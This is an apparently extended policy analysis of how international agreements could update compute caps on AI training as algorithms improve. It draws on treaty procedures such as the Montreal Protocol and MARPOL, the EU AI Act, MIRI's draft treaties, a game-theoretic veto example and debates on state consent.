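The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of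 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The finding still matters for a training cap, because capability is driven by both training compute and efficiency. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if capability improves twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Efficiency gains compound, so speeding them up by a factor *k* turns *g* into *g*^*k*. A developer's *g* of 3 would rise to between about 16 (3^2.5) and 27 (3^3). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and the calculation assumes that the index tracks efficiency and compute closely.

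### How far a fixed limit drifts

If a cap suits the algorithms in use when the parties propose it but takes effect *L* years later, it will by then be too loose by a factor of *g*^*L*. The table applies this formula to a 12-month lag and to the four observed cases, using assumed values of *g*.

| Lag | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Montreal Protocol, 13 months | 2.1 | 3.3 | 12 |
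| Chemical Weapons Convention, 600 days | 3.1 | 6.1 | 44 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 20 months | 3.2 | 6.2 | 46 |
| MARPOL, 28 months | 5.0 | 13 | 215 |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* = 3 each year and a new cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect 600 days after the parties propose it, the cap would allow models that would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of the proposal. This sixfold drift is *g*^*L*, where *L* is the lag in years. If research sped up so that a year's efficiency gains took six months, the drift would be *g*^(2*L*), the same as if the lag had doubled.

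These figures apply on the day the cap takes effect, and the cap keeps getting looser until another replaces it. If the parties changed the cap once a year, with a 12-month lag and a *g* of 3, each cap would be 3 times too loose when it took effect and 9 times too loose just before the next one. To keep the drift below 2, they would need a new cap every 7.6 months (12 × log 2 / log 3), and each would have to take effect immediately, perhaps under an emergency power. If *g* were 10, they would need a new cap every 3.6 months.

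The parties could avoid much of this by setting the cap at the level they expect to need when it takes effect. If they expected a *g* of 3 and a 600-day lag, they would propose about one-sixth of the cap they wanted on the day they proposed it. The lag would then matter only to the extent that their forecast was wrong, but it could be badly wrong. If *g* turned out to be 10, the cap would still be about seven times too high when it took effect.

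### Limits that fall on a schedule

States can extend the same idea over several years by agreeing on a schedule of reductions in advance, which removes the lag for each one. A cap that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years.

Forecasting errors would also compound. If efficiency had actually grown tenfold a year, the cap would be 37 times too loose after three years. If it had only doubled each year, the cap would be about 3.4 times too strict, and developers could no longer train models that the original agreement had allowed. A cap that is too strict is probably easier to correct, because companies would press their governments to raise it, as computer exporters did with the old performance limits. A leading state has much less reason to complain about a cap that is too loose. Negotiators who are unsure of *g* therefore have some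 reason to choose a steep schedule, if they can get everyone to sign it.

An AI agreement would need a way to make exceptions. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the HCFC exemptions of 2018, they also added a sentence that lets them permit any production necessary for uses they agree are essential, according to the United Nations. The next such exemption will therefore not need another adjustment to the protocol. An AI agreement could similarly allow larger training runs for narrow scientific models, but developers would then have a reason to describe general models as narrow ones.

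A cap cannot keep falling indefinitely, because inspectors have to be able to find the computers that could exceed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at a *g* of 3, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later. The agreement would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller data centres. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

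Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, therefore argues that governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. This would lower *g*. If it fell from 3 to 1.5, a fixed cap would take 20.5 months instead of 7.6 to become twice as loose. Governments could check compliance by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, but states might refuse access to secret programmes. Restrictions aimed at people would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

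### Gains that come after training

Even a perfect forecast of training efficiency would not keep capability steady if developers improved their models in other ways. Since 2024 companies have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that such models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others on three measures of capability. Developers began using more computation to produce answers at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

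Training estimates often count only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. An agreement could also count all later training, but that would still leave out the compute a model uses to answer users. All the answers a popular model gives can together take much more compute than its training, even though each one takes far less.

A cap on computation per answer would be difficult to enforce, since a user could split a problem into many smaller requests. Barnett suggests that governments might have to monitor how developers run their models. This may not be very burdensome, because reaching dangerous capabilities by using more computation per answer might take so many chips that only large data centres could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

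### Limits tied to measured capability

An agreement could instead restrict any model that passed a certain test. The limit would then apply however the model had improved, whether through better algorithms, more training or longer answers, and the parties would not need to predict *g*.

A limit based on test results would come too late to prevent the training of a dangerous model, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Barnett argues that other states could not be sure a developer had deleted every copy of the model. Parties could test models at intervals during training, but a model's abilities do not always improve smoothly between tests.

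Developers could also game the tests. Companies now have a commercial reason to train models for well-known benchmarks, which makes the scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Under a limit based on test scores, a developer would instead want to score just below the limit. It could avoid training on the tested skills until after the test, or leave out tools that users would later add. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to inflate scores but would do little to stop developers from lowering them.

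The parties would also have to replace the tests often. Models soon score close to the maximum on a benchmark, and it then no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. This problem seems to be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability report of November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Each new test would need a new pass mark, which states would have to negotiate much as they would a new cap.

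The choice of test can also change the result. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures but no sign of it on the fourth, which came from a single benchmark, WeirdML V2. A state that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to prefer that benchmark.

People can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when a company cooperates with its evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has another threshold for when it observes or expects AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. In early November 2026 Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic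 said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Rival governments would have much less access to each other's developers and more reason to dispute the result.

The agreement could keep a compute cap but use a formula to divide it each year by the latest estimate of *g*, without a vote. The parties could still argue over which estimate to use. Ho's 80% interval for *g* is 2 to 50, so the formula could halve the cap or cut it to a fiftieth, and whoever chose the estimate would in effect set the cap.

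### Limits that expire

An expiry date forces the parties to revisit a limit even if nobody wants to propose a change. The treaty's text determines what happens if they fail to agree. If the limit lapses, as New START's limits did, a state that wants no limit only has to wait for the expiry date.

An AI agreement could avoid this by adapting Wassenaar's validity notes so that the cap drops unless the parties agree to renew it. But the reductions would still be scheduled in advance, so they would depend on the same forecast of *g*. The state with the best algorithms would also lose bargaining power, and it might refuse to sign or might withdraw when a reduction approached.

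If caps expired often, governments would have little time between negotiations. If *g* were 3 and the parties wanted to keep the drift below 2, each cap would have to expire after 7.6 months. With a lag of 13 months, as in the Montreal case, a government would have to propose the next cap more than five months before the current one took effect.

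## How AI laws and draft AI agreements would change their own limits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a compute threshold and a way to change it without passing a new law. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Developers may still train and sell models above the threshold.

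### The EU's threshold

Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission must change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, the kind of regulation it also uses for the EU's export control list. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the change, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of the governments. If neither objects, the new figure applies in all 27 member states.

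A change could therefore take effect three to six months after adoption, on top of the time the Commission needs to draft it. No single government can veto the change or opt out of it. Either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet, and it is not obvious whether it should raise or lower the threshold. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own draft agreement. That is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models. But smaller training runs can now produce capabilities that once took 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to lower it.

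The exact figure matters less under the Act than it would in a cap. The Commission can place a model below the threshold under the same duties, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also affect how many models the threshold covers without changing the number. In guidelines of July 2025, it explained which calculations count towards the total, including those that developers use to generate artificial training data. The Parliament and the Council have no formal right to object to guidelines.

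The United States briefly had a threshold that was even easier to change. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Secretary of Commerce could revise the figure (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). President Trump later revoked the order (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*), which also ended the Secretary's power to revise the figure.

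### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is much harder to amend. Under Article 28, a party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it after receiving the conference's opinion. An approved amendment enters into force 30 days after all parties have accepted it, so any party can block it. The convention has no annex with an easier procedure.

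This matters little for now, because the convention contains no compute threshold. States could add one in a protocol, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the usual way to settle the details of a framework convention. But the threshold would bind only the states that ratified the protocol.

### Two drafts of a cap

MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. It has drafted two versions of an agreement that would cap AI training. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised it that November.

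Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement. Developers must report runs above 10^22 FLOP before starting them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Several models available in 2025 had already used more compute than that, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the figure is low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and because MIRI expected algorithms to keep improving during the one or two years before an agreement took effect. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would be equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 2025 efficiency, or about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Once in effect, the draft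 agreements would restrict research on better training methods to try to slow these gains.

Both drafts count a run's total operations and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, and apply the limit to whichever is higher, so a developer cannot fit a larger run under the limit by switching to 8-bit numbers. The technical body can propose changes to this counting rule as well as to the limits.

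The drafts differ most in who decides on changes.

| Provision | Book treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary change to a threshold | Majority of council members voting | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Emergency change | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
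| Keeping an emergency change after that | Majority of council members voting | Approval of every council member |
| Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP | Report first; 30 days without a reply counts as approval | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exemptions for particular uses | Two-thirds of the council | Director-General, unless a council member vetoes |
| Amending the articles | Every party accepts, or the council recommends the change and no party rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the council |

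The book treaty would create an agency modelled on the one that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agency's council would make decisions collectively, and no member could veto a new threshold. Elected members would serve two-year terms, with seats shared fairly among regions. The treaty's 90-day rule for amendments resembles the convention's no-objection rule, except that an objection would not lead to a vote, so one party could stop an amendment.

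In the November 2025 agreement, the two leading AI powers govern a coalition that other states can join. The other parties may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them, and the text does not require their acceptance before an amendment takes effect. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to agree on a change. Fewer parties take less time to consult, but two rivals may find it harder to agree than fifteen states would to form a majority.

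Scher and colleagues also see the consensus requirement as a protection, because it helps the agreement resist pressure to relax its limits. Improving algorithms weaken this protection, because they allow more capable AI to be built within the same limit. A state that wants a looser limit can therefore often get the same effect by vetoing every cut.

The annotations to the book treaty acknowledge that governments may refuse to give an international agency so much authority. As a possible compromise, they suggest using different procedures to change different definitions, depending on how important each one is and how quickly technology might make it outdated. Under such a rule, the council might change the list of approved verification methods by majority vote but need consensus to change the main cap.

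### What the Coalition Technical Body would know

In the November 2025 agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them, test models and propose new thresholds. It would have much better evidence than the scientific panels that now advise governments on AI. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the body's staff all of its training code and data and estimate the run's size. The staff could ask for copies of the model at intervals during the run and stop it if they found worrying abilities.

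Developers could use only methods on an approved list for these runs. The list would help the body notice unexpected progress, because developers would have to request approval before using a new algorithm, and inspectors might catch those who used one secretly. Tests on the finished models would then show how much capability a given amount of compute produced. States need this figure to revise a cap.

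However, the body would learn most about training that developers had declared. It would have to rely on governments' intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections to find secret projects, which are the most likely to use methods it has not approved.

### An emergency cut from day 0 to day 31

Suppose the technical body discovers a training method that achieves with 10^23 FLOP what used to take 10^24. That would equal about two years of progress at a *g* of 3. On day 0 the Director-General, who heads the body, decides that waiting would pose a security risk and lowers the main limit to 10^23 FLOP.

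Under either draft, the cut binds every party immediately, without parliamentary approval or a notice period. The drafts have no special rule for training runs already under way, but a party that discovers a run above the limit must halt it. A run that had already passed 10^23 FLOP would apparently have to stop, and it could resume only with the technical body's approval.

Under the book treaty, the council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached one after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. The quorum is ten of the fifteen members, so six votes can be enough if only ten attend, and eight are always enough. If eight members approve the cut and the United States objects, the new limit of 10^23 FLOP is nonetheless in force on day 31, and American developers have to obey it. The council could adopt the cut even if the United States and China both voted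 against it.

Under the November 2025 agreement, the American objection is enough to return the limit to 10^24 FLOP on day 31, even if China and all the other parties want to keep the lower one. The cut also lapses if either the United States or China never responds, because both must approve it. For an ordinary change, silence seems to count as consent, since Article XIV lets the technical body change such details subject only to a veto. A Director-General who expected the council to stay silent rather than object might therefore do better to avoid the emergency procedure.

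A developer who waited for the cut to lapse could finish a training run at the old limit of 10^24 FLOP within two weeks. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to do that much computation. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days, so the run could end around day 43.

The November 2025 agreement leaves unclear whether the United States could end the cut before day 31. Under one clause, emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". Another clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies. If a veto applies at once, an emergency change may last only until the first government objects, perhaps a few hours.

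If a cut cannot be vetoed for 30 days, the Director-General might be able to keep the lower limit indefinitely by repeating the cut each month. Neither draft forbids this. The council can recall the Director-General, but under the November 2025 agreement this appears to require both members' consent, so China could block the recall of a Director-General whose cuts it liked. Appointing a Director-General also requires both members' consent, so either government could leave the post empty when a four-year term ended. It would then be unclear who, if anyone, held the emergency power.

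After day 31, China could also hold American developers to a much lower limit by refusing their runs one at a time. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site, and either side may refuse. The United States could do the same to Chinese developers. If both refused every such run, the effective cap would be 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the official one.

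If the council deadlocks over a cut, the limit rises again. The inspectors' veto makes this less dangerous, because a run cannot start without their approval. But the veto is a crude substitute for a new threshold. A government might use it to delay a competitor's harmless product, which would give the competitor's government a reason to retaliate. Under the book treaty, a developer with a permitted run does not depend on a rival's inspectors, and can start after 30 days if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time.

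MIRI does not seem to have changed these rules since. Its May 2026 summary describes the same 30-day limit and veto. Scher and colleagues kept the two main thresholds and the American and Chinese council in a conference version of their paper that year. MIRI's online publication list included no newer draft on 24 November 2026.

### Proposals that leave the number to experts or annual meetings

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, national AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count compute. They could also supplement the threshold with other measures. Developers above the threshold would have to let the institutes, or other public bodies, test their models during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure the developer paused.

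This treaty is "conditional" because training above the threshold can continue until the institutes find such a risk. As under the EU's law, an outdated threshold would therefore do less harm than an outdated cap. But if efficiency gains let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, nobody would have to test them.

The proposal does not include a voting rule for the institutes. If the American institute wanted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the British one wanted 10^25, the proposal gives no way to choose between them. China, which Scholefield and colleagues consider an essential party, had no official national institute when they wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The institutes belong to governments, so a disagreement between experts could easily become a disagreement between states.

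A 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global compute cap would let the member states decide when to change the cap. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the cap would start at 10^21 FLOP, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Unlike the IAEA's procedure for its reporting lists, these reviews would not depend on a request. But Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, have argued for more frequent revisions, as often as every couple of months.

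The proposals for international agreements also start from different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found initial thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. At a *g* of 3, algorithmic progress would take more than eight years to produce a difference that large. Negotiators might therefore find it harder to agree on the first number than on how to update it, especially since the proposals attach different consequences to crossing the threshold.

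### Why a leader might veto a cut that benefits both sides together

A veto can stop a change even when it would give two rivals a combined gain. Suppose one state leads in AI and another follows, and the technical body recommends a lower cap. In invented units of value, the reduction in danger is worth 4 to each state. But both lose the benefits of larger training runs, which are worth 5 to the leader and 2 to the follower. The leader would be 1 worse off (4 − 5) and the follower 2 better off (4 − 2). Together they would gain 1, but the leader vetoes the cut.

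The follower could offer the leader something in return for accepting a tighter cap, perhaps a trade concession or a limit on some other weapon. Any concession worth between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than under the old cap. The table shows the result with a concession worth 1.5, and also with a rule that tightens the cap automatically unless both states agree otherwise.

| Rule | Result | Leader | Follower |
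|---|---|---|---|
| Each state has a veto, no payment | Old cap stays | 0 | 0 |
| Each state has a veto, follower pays 1.5 | Cap tightens | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cap tightens unless both agree otherwise | Cap tightens | −1 | +2 |

Under the automatic rule, the leader would need the follower's consent to keep the old cap. The follower gains 2 from the cut, so it would want at least 2 in return for consenting. Avoiding the cut is worth only 1 to the leader, so the leader does not offer that much, and the cap tightens.

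Payments are hard to arrange between rivals. The leader knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them. If it claimed the cut would cost it 6.5, it would have to ask for at least 2.5, which is more than the cut is worth to the follower, and the deal would fail. Scholefield and colleagues discuss sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade with outsiders as ways to attract states to an agreement, but in this example the state that needs persuading is the leader, which has the least need for shared benefits or trade.

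The automatic rule requires no payment for each cut, but the leader may refuse to accept the rule. Suppose the original agreement is worth 3 to the leader, which expects five cuts like this one. With a veto, the leader can block all five and keep the 3. Under the automatic rule it would lose 5, leaving it at −2, so it would not sign. The follower would gain 10 from the five cuts, so it could offer the leader more than 5 at the start. The follower would then have to trust the leader not to take the payment and withdraw before the cuts were made. Both MIRI drafts discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, but a powerful state might ignore those conditions.

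A state that is unsure of staying ahead has more reason to accept the automatic rule. If *p* is the chance that it will be the leader when a cut is due, it expects to gain −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, from the cut. This is positive when *p* is below two-thirds. Two evenly matched rivals would each expect to gain 0.5 from every cut, so both could prefer the automatic rule to a veto. A state that was 90% sure of its lead would expect to lose 0.7 from each cut.

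The United States has a narrow lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the country paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Such a short lead might make American negotiators more willing to accept automatic cuts, but they might also decide that giving up any of it is too risky.

The automatic rule can also force a cut that does more harm than good. If the lower cap cost the leader 7 instead of 5, the leader would lose 3 overall and the follower would still gain 2, so together they would be 1 worse off. The leader could pay the follower between 2 and 3 to keep the old cap. If they failed to agree on a price, the cut would go ahead.

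Under MIRI's November 2025 agreement, the leader in this example can veto a lower cap, but the follower's inspectors can refuse to approve the leader's runs. The follower could offer to approve more of those runs in return for a modest cut to the cap, which both sides might find easier to negotiate than a concession on an unrelated issue.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not publicly agreed on any limit on training, joint technical body or procedure for changing rules. In 2024 they had reached an understanding that restricted AI control over nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, their heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a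 security research centre at Tsinghua University. After another summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

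Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with steps of this kind. In the first stage, the two governments make a joint declaration on the responsible use of AI and start tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information on their most important systems each year, and tell each other in advance about large training runs. They negotiate limits on training only in the third stage. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have announced no exchange of data on chips or training runs. They would need such an exchange before they could agree on a cap or on how to change it.

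## What states give up: consent and parliamentary control

Any procedure fast enough to keep an AI cap up to date would require the participating states to give up some control over their obligations. A change might bind a state that opposed it. A government might take on new obligations without its parliament's approval. States might also come to depend on experts they do not control.

None of the procedures in the table requires states to ratify a change, so all of them can bypass parliaments. They differ in the other two losses.

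| Procedure | Can a change bind a state that opposes it? | Role of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Yes, after a two-thirds vote | Panels assess first, and the parties decide |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Yes, after a two-thirds vote | The Director-General evaluates, and states decide |
| Wassenaar lists | No | Governments send their own experts |
| Tacit acceptance under MARPOL | No, if the state objects in time | Government delegates decide |
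| IAEA reporting lists | Yes, if the Board approves | A group open to all members advises the Board |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | The United States and China: for 30 days at most. Other parties: yes | A technical body proposes new thresholds, which take effect unless vetoed |

Governments and parliaments sometimes want different protections. A minister may be glad to avoid a difficult ratification vote but refuse to let foreign governments outvote the country. A legislature may care more about who within its own country agreed to a change.

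### Consent to a procedure

Every party to the Montreal Protocol ratified a text that allowed binding adjustments, so even an outvoted state arguably consented to them in advance. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that such innovations push at the boundaries of the law but do not depart significantly from the principle of consent.

A further argument for tacit acceptance comes from the legal scholar Michael Bowman, whom Fitzmaurice quotes. He holds that a state's failure to object can often count as consent, as long as the state had a formal opportunity to dissent. This argument does not apply to an adjustment, which binds a state even if it objects. Silence is also weak evidence that a government can comply with what it has accepted. After the SOLAS amendments of 1981, Brazil told the IMO that it would have trouble complying and sent its own timetable.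 Colombia reported in 1986 that it could not afford to carry out a MARPOL amendment.

The main weakness of advance consent is that a state gives it without knowing what the changes will be. A government that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 had agreed to halve its use of CFCs, and four years later an adjustment required it to stop by 1996. According to the United Nations' *Treaty-Amending Procedures*, when the organisation asked governments about simplified amendment in the early 1980s, Cuba wanted the parties to keep approving each change "in due form". Italy thought the proposals assumed a centralised international community that was unlikely to emerge, but the Netherlands said states would find treaties less and less acceptable if they could not adapt them.

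Fitzmaurice accepts that states can grant a power to bind dissenters but thinks lawyers should not easily presume they have done so, because such a power encroaches on sovereignty. She calls decisions under such a power "international legislation" and gives Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol as the only explicit example in an environmental treaty. The parties have adopted adjustments under the article at seven meetings, so her statement that they have never used it is right only about its voting rule.

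Jutta Brunnée, a scholar of international law, gives formal consent a smaller role. In the theory Brunnée developed with Stephen Toope, which Fitzmaurice summarises, states come to understand their interests and obligations by dealing with one another. A rule has authority if it grows out of their shared understandings and if the process meets certain standards, which require rules to be clear, general and consistent with one another, and officials to act in line with them. Members of a treaty conference that works this way take part in making its law, so the conference does not simply impose it on them.

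It can be difficult to decide when states share an understanding. A majority will tend to think that they do, and a state that disagrees has no clear test to appeal to. Ratification is slow, but it leaves no doubt about who is bound. Brunnée partly recognises this, noting that states may insist on formal consent where their shared understandings are thin, for example when they negotiate controls on new substances, and that the requirement then lets them take part as equals. The Montreal Protocol fits this account because it requires ratification to control new chemicals but not to tighten limits on those it already covers. The United States and China have few shared understandings about how much AI capability is too much, so Brunnée's account suggests that they would want to consent formally to each important change, at least at first.

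### The case for binding dissenters

*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) argues that international law relies too heavily on consent. If every state can refuse, states can adopt only changes that leave each of them at least as well off (Pareto improvements). They lose many changes that would help some states more than they hurt others (Kaldor-Hicks improvements). The cap reduction that an AI leader would veto in the earlier numerical example is one of these. The winners could in theory compensate the losers, but bargaining gets harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement. By 2012 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members, which had spent more than a decade on a round of talks without reaching agreement.

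Guzman answers three arguments for the consent requirement. The first is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. Guzman replies that states often break such rules, and that a rule that many break can still do good, as the ban on war crimes does if it prevents some of them. The second is that imposed rules lack legitimacy, but hardly anyone thinks a national law is illegitimate unless every citizen agrees to it. The third is that a veto protects states from harmful rules, which is true, but it also blocks many beneficial ones.

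Guzman proposes more use of "soft law" rather than letting states impose binding obligations on one another by vote. Soft law here means norms from international organisations and tribunals that are not strictly binding but that states would face more pressure to follow. For AI, a technical body could publish a recommended compute cap and expect governments to explain any departure from it. A state with a strong lead in AI could ignore the recommendation with few consequences.

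When the need for consent blocks a treaty, states may act outside it. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, looked at competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether international law was moving away from consent. It mostly was not, but states were going around it through informal bodies and unilateral action, where consent mattered less and there was often a pronounced hierarchy. American chip controls fit this pattern, since they affect companies in many countries whose governments had no vote on them. A small state comparing procedures for AI should therefore consider that, without a binding vote, it may have no say at all.

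Guzman's answer about compliance is his least convincing when applied to a cap on AI training. Armies that obey the laws of war still protect people when other armies do not. But if the United States observes a lower cap and China ignores it, the United States may lose its lead. Guzman concedes in a footnote that some arms control agreements depend on reciprocity, with each state complying only while the other does, and that reciprocity is more likely to work when the states have consented.

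Besson (2016) gives a different reply in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*. States persistently and reasonably disagree about what is right, and there is no world parliament where their peoples could settle such questions as equals. Requiring the consent of democratic states gives each people an equal voice. This argument is more fundamental than a dispute over gains and losses, because adding those up assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a gain. Klabbers (2025) points out in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* that negotiators can often resolve a conflict of interests by offering compensation, but find it much harder to compromise over values. A government that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival and one that sees it as a cure for poverty may find no trade that both would accept.

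However, Besson's argument applies only to democratic states whose consent is free, fair and informed, so it does not support a veto for China. The reasons for giving China one would be practical, since a cap on AI would achieve little without China.

### The democratic objection

Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, predicted that as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies, people would increasingly ask whether those bodies were democratic enough. Bodansky (2008) asked whether a majority of the ozone treaty's parties should be able to make the others cut their production. Voters can remove their own government if it passes an unpopular law, but they cannot remove the foreign governments that outvote it. One vote per state also represents people unequally, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more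 than 1.4 billion.

Defenders of these procedures can reply that parliamentary control is often weaker than it looks. A parliament usually sees a treaty after negotiators have finished it and can only accept or reject the whole text. Open meetings, early consultation and published reasons might give legislators more influence than a late vote. A veto also protects a country only from obligations, not from what other countries do. If a company in one country trained a dangerous model, voters in other countries would have had no say in that decision, even if their parliaments had kept their veto.

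This reply is strong when a rule prevents serious harm across borders. It is weaker when the parties use the same procedure for something else, as opponents of adding an emissions charge to MARPOL feared. Parliaments therefore have good reason to care about a procedure's scope as well as its voting rule.

### Delegation under United States law

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Critics of international delegation argue that a binding vote abroad avoids both steps and gives power to officials whom no American appointed. Defenders of delegation answer that the Senate approved the procedure along with the treaty, and that Congress can pass a later statute that overrides the result in American courts. The United States would then be breaking its international obligation.

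The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, came close to this question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). A 1997 adjustment had required industrialised countries to stop producing and using methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then allowed 8,942 tonnes at an extra meeting in March 2004. Companies could newly produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes of this, and the rest would come from existing stocks.

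In their decisions, the parties also told governments to take available stocks into account. American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the whole exemption, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply and also let other users draw on the stocks. The environmental group NRDC sued, arguing that the agency had broken the law by departing from the decisions. To show that it had a right to sue, NRDC relied on estimates that the extra chemical would give skin cancer to two to four of its nearly half a million members.

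NRDC lost on the main question because the judges held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. In their view, the Protocol contained only an agreement to agree about critical uses, and the later decisions were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation. The opinion compares the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour that members of a fuel-saving treaty later agree on, which would clearly not be American law. The other parties had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States, which supported this reading.

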